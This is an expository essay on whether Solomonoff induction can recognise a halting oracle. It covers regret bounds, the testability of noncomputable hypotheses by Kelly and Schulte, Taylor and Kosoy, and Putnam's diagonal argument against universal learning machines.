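In a reply to Dai that Ben Goertzel forwarded to the mailing list, Moshe Looks pointed out that the halting problem is unsolvable only for programs of unlimited length. A computable box could answer correctly for every program of up to S bits, where S might be the number of atoms in the universe. Looks would have guessed that the aliens had built such a box. In the exchange about Friedman's device, Timothy Chow had imagined rival extraterrestrials who warn us that the hyperaliens simply stored the answers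 that humans could check.

The observation behind this reply is correct. Any finite list of answers is computable because a program can contain it, so some computable box always fits the scientists' record. The guardian in Dai's story therefore had better explanations available than chance.

Goertzel went further, arguing that a finite mind should give "noncomputable" and "noncomputable with the resources I have" the same probability because it cannot find evidence that distinguishes them. This does not follow, because two hypotheses can fit all the evidence a person will ever see and still deserve different prior probabilities.

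Finney preferred to accept the zero probability. He argued that anyone who really believes in the universal prior should conclude that the aliens are cheating, and should take no more interest in a genuine oracle than in a formula that is both true and false. The comparison is poor because the halting proof shows only that no program can answer every halting question. It doesn't rule out that something other than a program could. Bruno Marchal made a related point in the same discussion, that standard set theory can describe such oracles without any apparent contradiction. We may have good physical reasons to think them very unlikely, but those reasons don't justify a probability of zero.

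Dai replied to Looks that a box that is right about all programs of up to S bits in effect contains the first S digits of Omega. Those digits are incompressible, so the shortest program that imitates such a box has about S bits and a weight of about 2^(−S). As S grows, the inductor's probability that the box is right up to S falls to zero, whereas a human's would level off at some positive number. Even if we had verified the box for every program of up to S bits, the inductor would assign a probability of only about 2^(−100) that it is right up to S + 100.

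### The price of a long run of correct answers

That last figure is consistent with high confidence in the box, because it covers an enormous number of answers. There are roughly 2^S programs of up to S bits. For S = 20 that is about a million, and the step to S + 100 adds more than 10^36 further questions, over which the inductor's extra loss of about 100 bits is spread. Raising S from 20 to 21 adds about a million questions and, on average, about one bit of loss. By Dai's estimate, then, the inductor gives roughly even odds that the box will answer all of the next million questions correctly, which requires near certainty about almost every one.

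This is the halting-table bound in another form. If the scientists take their questions from a fixed computable list, M's total loss on n answers is at most about 2 log₂ n bits, plus lower-order terms and a constant.

The box gives 8,760 answers in a year if it is asked one question per hour. The main term is then about 26 bits, and the lower-order terms add about 15. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 500 bits. The inductor's total loss is then at most 541 bits, or about 0.06 bits per answer, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96% for the correct answer. After ten years, the limit on total loss is about 549 bits, and the typical probability is at least 99.5%.

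We can also work out what the inductor thinks of the guardian's explanation. Under the hypothesis that the box tosses a fair coin for each answer, the year's record x has a probability of 2^(−8760). If w is this hypothesis's starting weight, its weight at the end of the year is

$$\frac{w\,2^{-8760}}{M(x)}\ \le\ \frac{2^{-8760}}{2^{-541}}\ =\ 2^{-8219}$$

So with a fixed list of questions, the inductor almost rules out pure chance and gives its weight to hypotheses like the ones Looks described, such as "run the first 16,384 programs on the list until 5,000 have stopped, then answer no for the rest". No hypothesis in the mixture is equivalent to "this is an oracle", but as the list grows, hypotheses with larger numbers replace those that fail.

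### How the scientists choose their questions

Suppose that, instead of using a fixed list, the tester draws programs at random from a computable source, without regard to the box's answers. The mixture contains a hypothesis that draws all n programs in advance, runs them until a given number have stopped, and then prints the questions and answers in turn. M's loss on the whole record therefore exceeds the loss of someone who knows the source and the answers by at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant.

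In a particular run, M may predict the questions better than the source's own probabilities do, and its loss on the answers can then be larger. On average, M cannot do better than those probabilities, because no one can forecast random draws better than someone who knows the probabilities behind them. M's expected loss on the answers is therefore also at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant.

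The bound fails if each question depends on the earlier answers. Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* show that the halting table is enough to compute Omega, and a tester can compute it one digit at a time. The tester first asks about a program that approximates Omega from below and stops if the running total exceeds 1/2. If the answer is that the program stops, the first binary digit of Omega is 1, and the tester next asks about 3/4. If the answer is that it never stops, the digit is 0, and the tester next asks about 1/4. Each answer halves the interval that contains Omega and gives one more digit.

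A year of such questions yields 8,760 digits of Omega. M's total loss on the record is within a constant of 8,760 bits, or about one bit per answer, so the box is now as hard to predict as a coin flip. The hypothesis that ran all the programs in advance no longer helps, because the later programs aren't known until the box has answered the earlier questions.

The guardian's verdict is much closer to the truth here. M assigns the digits of Omega at most a fixed multiple of the probability that a fair coin assigns them, so the weight of the coin hypothesis never falls below some positive bound, however long the box keeps answering correctly. But someone who is sure the box is an oracle can't forecast these digits any better.

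In a later variant of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand digits of Omega. Mathematicians slowly work out some of the digits for themselves, and each one matches the sheet. As with the two Omega devices, the inductor loses about a thousand bits on the sheet and then learns to expect the matches. Although the digits are incompressible, it doesn't have to give each further match a probability of one half, because the sheet is already in its data and "the mathematicians' digits copy the sheet" is a simple computable rule.

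### Stronger boxes

The objection about prediction also applies again, even for fixed lists, if the aliens sell a box that decides whether programs with a halting oracle halt. The ordinary inductor can then lose a fixed amount per answer forever, as in the earlier example of programs that look up digits of Omega.

Inductors whose hypotheses can use an oracle have the same problem with higher-level boxes. A level-1 box answers halting questions about ordinary programs, a level-2 box answers them about programs that can consult a level-1 box, and so on. The table shows how the total loss on n answers can grow in the worst case, for fixed computable lists of questions.

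| Hypotheses in the mixture | Level-1 box | Level-2 box | Level-3 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | like log n | in proportion to n | in proportion to n |
| Programs with a level-1 oracle | bounded | like log n | in proportion to n |
| Programs with a level-2 oracle | bounded | bounded | like log n |

Each inductor gives zero weight to the box one level above its own, yet its average loss in predicting that box shrinks towards zero. It can fail badly at predicting the box two levels above. Dai's regress therefore applies to belief one level earlier than to prediction.

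### Predicting the answers and crediting an oracle

In Dai's strongest contrast, a human's confidence in the box would level off at a positive number. Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability to the claim that the box is always right. If their forecasts reflected that claim, every correct list of answers, however long, would get a probability of at least 1%, and their total log loss would never exceed 6.7 bits.

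No computable forecaster can place 1% on the correct list at every length, because it would have to know which list is correct. If one could, its loss would be bounded. The inductor's regret against a computable forecaster is bounded, so the inductor's loss would be bounded too, and that happens only on computable sequences. A computable person can hold the belief as a sentence but cannot turn it into a probability for each answer. On some lists, such as Barzdiņš's table, every computable believer falls further and further behind the inductor, so the belief gets no weight.

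The ideal inductor expects each new answer from the box to be right, but gives zero probability to the box always being right. Laplace's rule treats a run of ones in the same way. After a million ones in a row, it gives a probability of about 0.999999 that the next bit will be a one, about even odds that the next million bits will all be ones, and zero probability that every future bit will be. Its total loss on n ones is log₂(n + 1) bits, which has the same main term as the sharper bound on M's loss on the halting table.

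The inductor can still become confident of individual answers that no finite observation could confirm. Dai suggested using the box to look for a proof that settles whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A program could go through all possible proofs from some axioms and stop if it found one that settled the question either way. An answer from the box that the program never stops would mean that no such proof exists. The inductor can give this a high probability, because it can express it as the prediction that a search it observes will report failure for ever, and an endless run of failures is a computable sequence. Only the claim that the box is right about every question on the list has to keep a probability of zero.

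A successful imitation needs to contain a number that is about 20 bits long after a million answers and about 40 bits long after a trillion. The oracle hypothesis would also explain why this number is exactly the one that makes all the answers correct, which the imitation leaves unexplained. A scientist who had to keep replacing a theory with a longer one would suspect that a simpler principle lay behind them all. The inductor cannot represent that principle, even though its theories keep growing by about one bit each time the number of answers doubles.

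In a 2012 post, Dai asked whether Solomonoff induction might be "good enough" in practice even without what we would consider correct beliefs. For a halting box and a fixed list of questions, the loss in predictive accuracy is small. Over a trillion answers, the inductor would lose about 40 bits, apart from lower-order terms and a constant. An impossible forecaster that knew what an oracle would say and assigned 1% probability from the start to the box being one would lose fewer than 7. Demski accepted in 2009 that a prior we could only approximate by computation would not strictly dominate Solomonoff's, but he still wanted one that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle when the evidence was strong enough.

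## What observation can establish about a noncomputable hypothesis

The scientists in Dai's story test the black box thoroughly and come to trust it. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), the logician Martin Davis objected to any such test. He imagined the unveiling of the first hypercomputer, a machine that does what no program can. Its engineers guarantee that it will print a noncomputable sequence of numbers, but the audience only ever sees finitely many of them. Any finite list is the start of both computable and noncomputable sequences.

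Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, liked this kind of argument but worried that it would also imply that nobody can know an ordinary computer multiplies correctly, because its finitely many products are also consistent with a machine that will go wrong later. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports the same objection, and *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* treats recognising an oracle as a case of the general problem of induction. Chow asked for a precise account of which extrapolations we allow ourselves, one that would rule out belief in hypercomputers but not in ordinary computers. Part of the answer comes from asking what an investigator who never stops observing would eventually conclude.

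### Four ways to test a hypothesis

*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) studies a program that reads a growing list of observations. After each one, the program judges a hypothesis true or false, or withholds judgement. The paper distinguishes several standards of success for such a program.

| Standard | What the verdict does | Example |
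|---|---|---|
| Verify with certainty | If the hypothesis is true, the program eventually announces "true" for good; otherwise it never does | A 1 will appear |
| Refute with certainty | If the hypothesis is false, the program eventually announces "false" for good; otherwise it never does | Every bit is 1 |
| Verify in the limit | The verdict settles on "true" if the hypothesis is true, and only then | Only finitely many 1s will appear |
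| Refute in the limit | The verdict settles on "false" if the hypothesis is false, and only then | Infinitely many 1s will appear |

To verify that only finitely many 1s will appear, a program can output "true" after each 0 and "false" after each 1. If the 1s stop, the output eventually stays at "true", but no finite number of observations can establish that the last 1 has appeared.

Deciding a hypothesis means both verifying and refuting it. A program can decide in the limit whether exactly one 1 will appear by answering "true" whenever it has seen exactly one and "false" otherwise, so its verdict changes at most twice. A second 1 proves the hypothesis false, but no finite number of observations can prove it true. Each standard requires success on every possible stream of observations. On a single known stream the task would be trivial, since a program could have the right verdict built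 in.

A program can check each product that Chow's ordinary computer gives, and a single error refutes with certainty the hypothesis that the machine always multiplies correctly. If the program answers "true" until it finds an error and "false" afterward, it also decides the hypothesis in the limit.

### The bare claim that a stream is noncomputable

Sterkenburg says it is hard to evaluate the thesis that nature is computable. If we evaluate it by observing a stream of bits, no program can correctly determine, for every stream, whether the stream is computable, even in the limit.

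No program that reads a stream digit by digit can have a verdict that settles on "noncomputable" for exactly the noncomputable streams. If one did, an adversary could feed it zeros until the verdict was something else, which must happen eventually because a stream that continued with zeros forever would be computable. The adversary then adds a digit of Omega, goes back to zeros until the verdict is again something else, adds the next digit, and so on. The verdict never settles on "noncomputable", but the stream is noncomputable, because anyone with a program for it could run the verdict program alongside, find the positions of Omega's digits and read off Omega.

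A verdict also cannot settle on "computable" for exactly the computable streams. Any finite string has a noncomputable continuation, and the verdict must be something other than "computable" somewhere along it. A program can search for a finite continuation that produces such a verdict, add it to the string and repeat. The resulting stream is computable, but the verdict on it never settles on "computable".

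These proofs apply to the claim that a stream is noncomputable in some unspecified way. An investigator may do better with a more specific hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that fix every observation

A complete hypothesis allows only one stream, such as the digits of Omega. No method can verify one with certainty, because the next observation might always contradict it. Kelly and Schulte credit this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. For the other standards, their theorem limits how noncomputable the hypothesis's predictions can be.

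| What a program can do with a complete hypothesis | If each observation has finitely many possible values | If each observation has infinitely many possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Refute with certainty | Predictions must be computable | Predictions need not be definable in arithmetic |
| Decide in the limit | Predictions must be computable | Predictions need not be definable in arithmetic |
| Verify in the limit | Predictions must be computable | Predictions need not be definable in arithmetic |
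| Refute in the limit | Predictions need not be definable in arithmetic | Predictions need not be definable in arithmetic |

A sequence of bits is definable in arithmetic if a formula about whole numbers picks out the positions of its ones using addition, multiplication, logic and phrases like "for every number" and "for some number". The halting table and the digits of Omega are noncomputable but definable.

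The proof for finitely many values resembles the earlier proof that only computable sequences have a bounded total loss. If a program verifies a complete hypothesis about a stream of bits in the limit, then on the stream that the hypothesis predicts, the program's verdict is "true" at every stage from some stage N onwards. A string is a survivor if the verdict along it has been "true" at every stage since N. Every opening segment of the predicted stream is a survivor.

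If a string that departs from the predicted stream had infinitely many surviving continuations, then at least one of its two one-bit extensions would too. Repeating the argument from that extension would give an infinite path, as König's lemma states in general. The verdict would stay at "true" forever along this path, even though the path is not the predicted stream. This contradicts the assumption that the program verifies the hypothesis, so every such string has only finitely many surviving continuations.

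A program with N built in computes the n-th prediction by listing survivors of increasing length until all survivors of some length agree on the n-th bit, which it then prints. They eventually agree because there are only finitely many incorrect strings of n bits, and beyond some length no survivor begins with any of them.

No program can therefore verify, even in the limit, that a source is printing Omega or the halting table. Nor can a program refute these hypotheses with certainty, because a program that answered "true" until the refutation came would verify them in the limit. Chow's two machines therefore differ. A program can settle on the right verdict about the multiplying computer, whatever that computer does, but not about a box that is supposed to print the whole halting table.

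Leshem's *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* gives another proof by König's lemma that no program can decide in the limit whether a box prints a given noncomputable sequence. Leshem concludes that accepting noncomputable physics would force us to revise Popper's account of falsification. This conclusion is too general, because the proof covers only hypotheses that specify every bit.

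### What a program can do with the halting table

A program can still refute the halting table in the limit. After n observations, it runs the first n programs for n steps each and guesses that those still running will never stop. It then counts how many observed entries match its guesses before the first mismatch. It outputs "true" whenever this count exceeds all earlier counts and "false" otherwise.

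If the observed table is correct, the guesses for any opening part of it eventually become right, so the count keeps setting records. If some entry is wrong, the guess for it eventually settles on the opposite value. The count can then no longer pass that entry, so the records stop and the verdict stays at "false". This works even when the wrong entry lists a program as halting when it never does, an error that running the program could never reveal. On a correct table, however, the verdict switches between "true" and "false" forever.

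### Observations that can be any whole number

If a single observation can be any whole number, however, a program can refute with certainty a complete hypothesis whose predictions no program can compute. An example is the hypothesis that the n-th observation is the number of steps the n-th program takes before it stops, or zero if it never stops. A program can check a positive number by running the n-th program for that many steps, and a zero by leaving the n-th program running in the background. Every observation that contradicts the hypothesis eventually fails one of these checks.

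König's lemma does not apply here, because it requires each string to have finitely many one-step continuations. With infinitely many branches, an infinite tree need not contain an infinite path. For example, the first branch might end after one step, the second after two, and so on. Predicting a zero by elimination would require ruling out every positive number first.

Kelly and Schulte extended the same device far beyond the halting problem. In simplified form, their stream marks every statement of arithmetic true or false. When it marks "some number has property P" as true, it also gives the smallest such number. A program can check simple calculations directly and compare the marks of complex statements with those of simpler ones. For instance, if the stream gives 17, "17 has property P" must be marked true. If "some number has property P" is marked false, no later entry may give an example.

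A stream that passes every check must be right about simple calculations, then about statements with one "some" or "every", then about those with two, and so on. Only one stream passes every check, and any other fails one after finitely many observations. Yet Tarski's theorem, on which Dai's truth device is based, shows that no formula of arithmetic defines which statements of arithmetic are true.

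Some checks require later entries, so the program may keep accepting a stream that already contradicts the hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte suggested a provocative reading, in which the program uses future observations to settle a question of pure logic. They did not know whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest has these properties.

### Why a Bayesian cannot match the program

Bayes' rule does not allow such a delay. Suppose the halting-time stream lists a program as never stopping, but the program stops after a trillion steps. This entry contradicts the hypothesis that the stream is correct, so a Bayesian must give that hypothesis probability zero as soon as the entry appears, while the computable method can wait a trillion steps.

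Suppose a method gives a complete hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, but does not settle on zero when the hypothesis is true. We could then find any of the hypothesis's predictions by searching for a long enough string after which the method still gives the hypothesis a positive probability. Such a string must be an opening segment of the predicted stream, so it contains the prediction. The predictions are therefore no harder to define than the method.

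It follows that no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can reliably test the hypothesis that the data are the stream of arithmetical truths, where a reliable test gives the hypothesis a probability that approaches one if it is true and zero if it is false. This includes the ideal inductor, whose probabilities are limit-computable, and any inductor whose hypotheses may use a halting oracle or the oracles a finite number of levels above it. Yet a simple program can refute the hypothesis whenever it is false.

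Kelly and Schulte note that each Bayesian does succeed on a set of streams to which it gives probability one. They leave open whether that is enough, or whether we should demand success on every stream. Success with probability one means little here, because a Bayesian of this kind has to give the hypothesis probability zero from the start, and it fails only on the one stream that would make the hypothesis true.

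### Oracles that also state halting times

Jessica Taylor arrived at a similar device while asking whether hypercomputers are a meaningful hypothesis. She started from Popper's criterion that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable. A box that only answers "stops" or "never stops" fails this criterion because, in general, we can't detect a wrong "stops", although we can detect a wrong "never stops" when the program stops.

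Taylor therefore considered a box that must also give a number of steps within which the program stops. Every false answer then fails some finite check. If the list of questions is fixed and the box gives exact numbers of steps, its answers form the halting-time stream.

Taylor extended the idea to boxes that answer more complex questions, such as whether some x stands in a given relation to every y. If the box answers yes, it must supply such an x, and the tester looks for a y for which the relation fails. If it answers no, the tester picks any x, and the box must supply a y for which the relation fails. Whenever the box is wrong, some choice by the tester exposes the mistake, and a program can find that choice by trying them all. Kelly and Schulte's stream had already combined all finite levels of such questions in one refutable hypothesis. Taylor added boxes that answer questions the tester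 chooses, and concluded that someone who counts falsifiable statements as meaningful cannot dismiss hypercomputers as meaningless.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that an observer receives only finitely many bits at a time, so an arbitrary whole number has to arrive digit by digit. A false box might print digits forever, and even after a million digits the tester would not know whether the number was going to end.

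Kosoy gave a systematic way for such a box to be false. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, also holds in structures that contain extra "nonstandard" numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a structure, a program that runs forever may count as stopping after a nonstandard number of steps. A box that answered according to the structure would report that the program stops, then print the digits of the step count forever. The tester could not show that the box was wrong without assuming more than Peano arithmetic.

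Questioning a yes-or-no box leads to the same difficulty. If the box says that a program stops, the tester can ask whether it stops within 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on. (Each question is about a new program that runs the original for that many steps, then stops if the original has stopped and loops forever if not.) A true oracle will eventually answer yes. If the box was wrong about the original program, it can correctly answer no every time, so the tester may become suspicious but will never find a contradiction.

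Kosoy also stated the general result that if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis in the long run, the hypothesis must describe a computable environment. For verification in the limit, this is the finite case of the 1995 theorem. Kelly and Schulte had already shown that writing numbers digit by digit can make a hypothesis harder to refute. One of their proofs encodes numbers as a stream of bits, with extra bits to mark where each number ends. A proper stream must contain infinitely many end marks, and a program can refute that condition only in the limit. As a result, a hypothesis that a program could originally refute with certainty becomes refutable only in the limit under the new coding.

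### A testable hypothesis that no computable world satisfies

Taylor accepted the objection and looked for a hypercomputer that answers each question with a single bit. Her second argument uses programs that print 0 or 1 if they ever stop. Given one of these programs, an arbitration oracle must answer with the bit the program prints, but if the program never stops, it may give either answer.

A tester can refute the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle by running programs and finding one whose output differs from the box's answer. No computer program could be such an oracle, because a second program could query the first about its own output and then print the opposite of the answer, as in the halting proof.

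This is compatible with the 1995 theorem because the hypothesis is incomplete. It doesn't specify the answers for programs that never stop. Kelly and Schulte had also covered incomplete hypotheses. If each observation has finitely many possible values and a program can refute the hypothesis with certainty, then a program can also eventually confirm each of the hypothesis's predictions. Here the predictions are about programs that stop, and we can confirm them by running those programs.

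In one of Kelly and Schulte's examples, the hypothesis is that the n-th bit is 0 whenever the n-th program stops. Its predictions are not computable, but a stream of zeros satisfies it, so it could be true in a computable world. Taylor's hypothesis, that the box is an arbitration oracle, can be true only in a noncomputable world. Given a fixed list of all the relevant programs, a program that accepts this hypothesis until the box gives a wrong answer decides it in the limit. If the box is an arbitration oracle, the program is right at every stage. A computable investigator can thus believe such a hypothesis on the basis of a sound testing method, but can never be certain of it.

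The ideal inductor cannot hold this belief, because it gives the hypothesis probability zero. Suppose a machine fed with coin flips printed a complete list of correct answers with probability greater than r, where r is a positive fraction. We can place a series of special programs on the list. Each one simulates the machine on all possible flips until runs with a total probability of r have printed an answer about that program, counting only runs that were right about the earlier special programs. It then prints the opposite of the more probable answer, so runs with a total probability of at least r/2 are wrong. Each special program eliminates different runs, so after more than 2/r of them, the eliminated runs would have a total probability above one, which is impossible. A simple program can therefore test a hypothesis that the ideal inductor rules out before seeing any data.

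Taylor also argued that testers who reason from Peano arithmetic cannot test for anything stronger than an arbitration oracle. A machine with such an oracle can go through the statements of arithmetic and mark each true or false. For each statement, it queries the oracle about a program that prints 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. The program may use the axioms and all earlier marks, so if the axioms are consistent, the marks never contradict one another. If we add an axiom that the box is a full halting oracle, the machine can give answers that nobody can refute from the axioms, though some may be false. A Bayesian considering both oracles might still prefer the full halting oracle as the simpler hypothesis, but only because of the prior.

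Kosoy thinks observation can still test the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle in some structure that satisfies the axioms. Confidence in it would grow extremely slowly, because a computable box that runs each program for a very long time and then guesses would pass every test until somebody ran the programs for longer.

### Tests for an actual box

In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) asked how people could test a supposed hypercomputer if they could see only its inputs, its outputs and the time it took. They distinguished a strong hypercomputer, which computes something no program can, from a weak one, which is only faster than every program.

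One approach is to set problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. Finney (2005), replying to Dai's story, worried that a box could pass by containing a fast algorithm for all such problems, which nobody had shown to be impossible and which would be far less surprising than an oracle. Dai suggested choosing a solution at random and building a hard problem around it, so that the testers know the answer to a problem they could not solve themselves. But the problems are still computable, so success would show only that the box was powerful.

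An interactive test can check answers that come with no simple proof. Suppose the box's answer is that two networks of points and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. In each round, the tester secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and has the box identify which one it was. If the structures are the same, the box can do no better than chance, and its probability of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Leitsch and colleagues note that interactive tests work for every problem a computer could solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. This class is very large, but it too contains only computable problems.

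Leitsch and colleagues show that having the box prove its answers to halting questions cannot work in general. If every program that stops had a proof of this shorter than some computable limit, we could solve the halting problem ourselves by trying all proofs up to that limit. So for any computable limit, some correct answers of "stops" need longer proofs. In addition, no proof system covers all the programs that never stop.

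They also considered asking the box for the digits of Omega and testing them for randomness. This would show little by itself, because the results of fair coin flips would pass the same tests.

The most useful test that Leitsch and colleagues propose is to ask the box halting questions whose answers people already know. A wrong answer would refute the claim that the box is an oracle. If the box answered every question correctly and took no longer on those with difficult proofs, that would suggest it was not searching for proofs. It might still have stored the answers, as Chow's rival extraterrestrials warned. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that such tests can provide only heuristic evidence for an oracle.

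### Evidence that comes from a theory

Observers might also come to believe in an oracle because a well-tested physical theory predicts one. Koskensilta (2004), replying in the discussion that Chow had started, imagined a theory of quantum gravity as well supported as any current theory. Someone discovers that the theory predicts an apparatus that decides whether a computable property holds for every whole number, and gives a counterexample if it does not. Physicists could test the apparatus on questions with known answers, then on open ones, and check any counterexamples on a computer. Koskensilta thought that if the theory also explained why the apparatus worked, worrying about the limits of finite evidence would make no more sense here than it does for general relativity.

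This seems to be how people would form the belief. Many other observations would already support the theory, so people would not have to rely on the apparatus's answers alone. But the theory could be slightly wrong in exactly the part that implies the apparatus is noncomputable, and a computable theory with nearly the same predictions would have passed the same tests.

Chow described a related puzzle. Suppose we use a supposed halting box to check whether a search for a contradiction in some very strong axioms of set theory would ever stop, and it outputs "no". We might take this as evidence that the axioms are consistent. If we already believed they were, we might take it as evidence for the physical theory behind the box. Or we might think we had learned nothing about either. A Bayesian can learn about both, by amounts that depend on how confident they were in each beforehand.

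Some authors have argued for noncomputable physics without appealing to a device. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, and concludes that no computer could simulate the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable statements about a system do not make its behaviour noncomputable. The system would have to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and we have no evidence that anything in nature does so. The reply is correct, since a laptop can calculate every step of a program even if nobody can prove whether the program will ever stop.

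Physical measurements could also test an incomplete hypothesis with noncomputable content. Leshem considers repeated noisy measurements whose average approaches a fixed value, and asks whether that value is a whole number in a given limit-computable set, such as the set of numbers that index halting programs. A program can average the measurements and check whether the average is within some margin of a whole number, shrinking the margin as measurements accumulate. If it is, the program answers with its current guess about whether that number is in the set. With probability one, the nearest whole number and the guess about it both eventually stop changing, so the program decides the question in the limit, although no program can compute the set. The observations have to identify only one number, whereas verifying the whole halting table would require the right answer for every program.

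## Whether any forecaster could do better

The regret bound compares the ideal inductor only with computable forecasters, which are programs that always halt with a probability for the next bit. This restriction is reasonable if nobody could forecast in any other way, but it excludes programs that sometimes fail to answer, people who have an oracle, and the ideal inductor itself, which no computer could run. If human thought is not computable, it also excludes ordinary people.

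### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. He required the machine to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

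The proof uses the construction described earlier, in which each bit is the one to which the machine gave the lower probability (or 1 in a tie). If a program can only approximate the probabilities, it can instead choose a bit whose probability is at most 0.51, and the proof still works. Because the machine is computable, a program can generate the sequence, so the sequence is a computable pattern. The machine never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 0.51, so it never learns the pattern.

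The procedure produces a simple alternating sequence when run against Laplace's rule. The rule starts by giving a 1 probability one half, so the first bit is 1. Its probability for another 1 then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which brings the probability back to one half, and the pattern repeats forever. Laplace's rule loses about 1,005 bits on the first thousand, slightly more than a forecaster that always assigns one half, although a very short program can predict every bit.

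The ideal inductor learns every sequence of this kind. A program that generates the sequence needs to contain only the forecaster's program and a few instructions for reversing its choices. If the forecaster's program has 10,000 bits, M's total loss is at most 10,000 bits plus a constant, however long the sequence is. The forecaster's loss is about a million bits over the first million bits of the sequence.

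Carnap replied that an inductive method need only detect laws of finite span, in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. In Putnam's example of a missed pattern, red things appear at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law. His reply is consistent, because a program can list all the deterministic laws of finite span, so a computable method can learn each of them. But a method limited to these laws is not universal, and Putnam insisted that existing scientific practice could establish the prime-number law.

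Putnam believed that scientific practice escaped his proof. Scientists keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, predict with the earliest one that fits the data, and move on when it fails. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will settle on it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg objects that the method's success depends entirely on the list. No program can list all the computable patterns, so a list that included them all would be an oracle. A Bayesian who gave some weight to every hypothesis on the same list would learn just as much. Scientific practice therefore has an advantage over computable forecasters only if people's ability to invent hypotheses is not computable.

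### Programs that may never answer

Putnam's proof requires a machine that always answers, because each new bit of the sequence depends on the machine's answer. Belot describes a program, found by Podnieks in 1975, that avoids the proof by sometimes running for ever. After n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n side by side. When it finds one that reproduces all n bits and prints another, it predicts that bit. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so Podnieks's program makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. If program number 10 generates the sequence, Podnieks's program always answers from the 1,024th bit onwards. On every computable sequence, the share of bits that it fails to predict correctly shrinks to zero.

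Podnieks's program is much less useful in a noncomputable world. On the digits of Omega, none of the first log₂ n programs will reproduce the data once n is large enough, so Podnieks's program searches forever without making a prediction. A forecaster who must predict the next bit before it arrives cannot wait for the program to finish.

Belot shows how to turn any program of this kind into a computable Bayesian forecaster that always answers. The forecaster starts with a probability of one half for each bit and runs the program while it calculates further decimal places. If the program answers after five steps, the forecaster gives the predicted bit a probability of 0.500001. If the answer takes ten steps, the probability exceeds one half by only 10 to the power −11, and if no answer ever comes, it stays at exactly one half. Whenever the program is right, the forecaster gives the correct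 bit a probability above one half. But an extra millionth of probability lowers the log loss by only about three millionths of a bit, so the forecaster does barely better than one that always assigns one half.

Some loss of confidence is unavoidable. Belot's example is the class of self-describing sequences. Each begins with k zeros followed by a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. One simple program learns them all with a single mistake, by counting the zeros and then running program k. On other data, it runs for ever if program k gives no output. A computable Bayesian can learn to give the correct next digit a probability above one half on all these sequences. But for any band around one half, however narrow, there is a self-describing sequence on which the Bayesian's probabilities keep returning to that band. The Bayesian also cannot give the computable sequences a total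 probability of one, even if it knows that its data are computable.

M doesn't give the computable sequences a total probability of one either, since it gives weight to hypotheses such as the fair coin. But it becomes confident on every computable sequence, which no computable Bayesian can do. M therefore outperforms the computable forecasters even in a computable world, which raises the question of whether anyone could use this advantage.

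### How closely a program can approximate M's forecasts

The inductor's forecasts are harder to approximate than M(x), because a forecast can fall when the estimate of M(x) rises. Suppose a program's estimates are 0.010 for a string x and 0.009 for x followed by a 1, which gives a forecast of 0.9. If the program then finds more ways of printing x followed by a 0, with a total probability of 0.020, the forecast drops to 0.3. Later discoveries may raise it again. The forecast eventually settles, so it is limit-computable, but until then more calculation can make it less accurate.

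Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that no program can approximate the inductor's forecasts from below. Their proof uses the copying stream and the hybrid forecaster that takes its forecasts for the odd bits from the inductor. If a program could approximate the inductor's forecasts from below, it could approximate the hybrid from below too, so M would dominate the hybrid. The inductor's total loss on the copied bits would then be bounded, which Lattimore and colleagues' counterexample rules out for unnormalized forecasts.

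Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate the inductor's forecasts from below. We start a sequence with ones. Since a sequence of ones is computable, the inductor must at some point give another 1 a probability above one half, and the program's estimate will eventually exceed one half too. An estimate from below never has to come down, so this result is final. We then print a 0 at that point, go back to printing ones until the estimate for another 1 again exceeds one half, print another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the inductor favours a 1 every time a 0 is due. This contradicts the theorem that it converges on every computable sequence.

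Normalizing M's forecasts leaves them limit-computable but does not make them easier to compute. Someone who knows that the data will never end might prefer to remove all the programs that print only finitely many bits, but Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable. Removing the right programs would require knowing which ones keep printing for ever, and a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print another bit.

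### A sequence that defeats M

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that a program with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable quantity to any desired accuracy. For M(x), we can first ask the oracle whether the rising estimate ever exceeds 1/2. This is a halting question, since we can write a program that stops when the estimate passes 1/2. If the answer is yes, we ask about 3/4 next, and if it is no, we ask about 1/4. Ten questions locate M(x) to within a thousandth, and further questions make the ratios as accurate as we like. The owner of a black box like Dai's could therefore run the ideal inductor.

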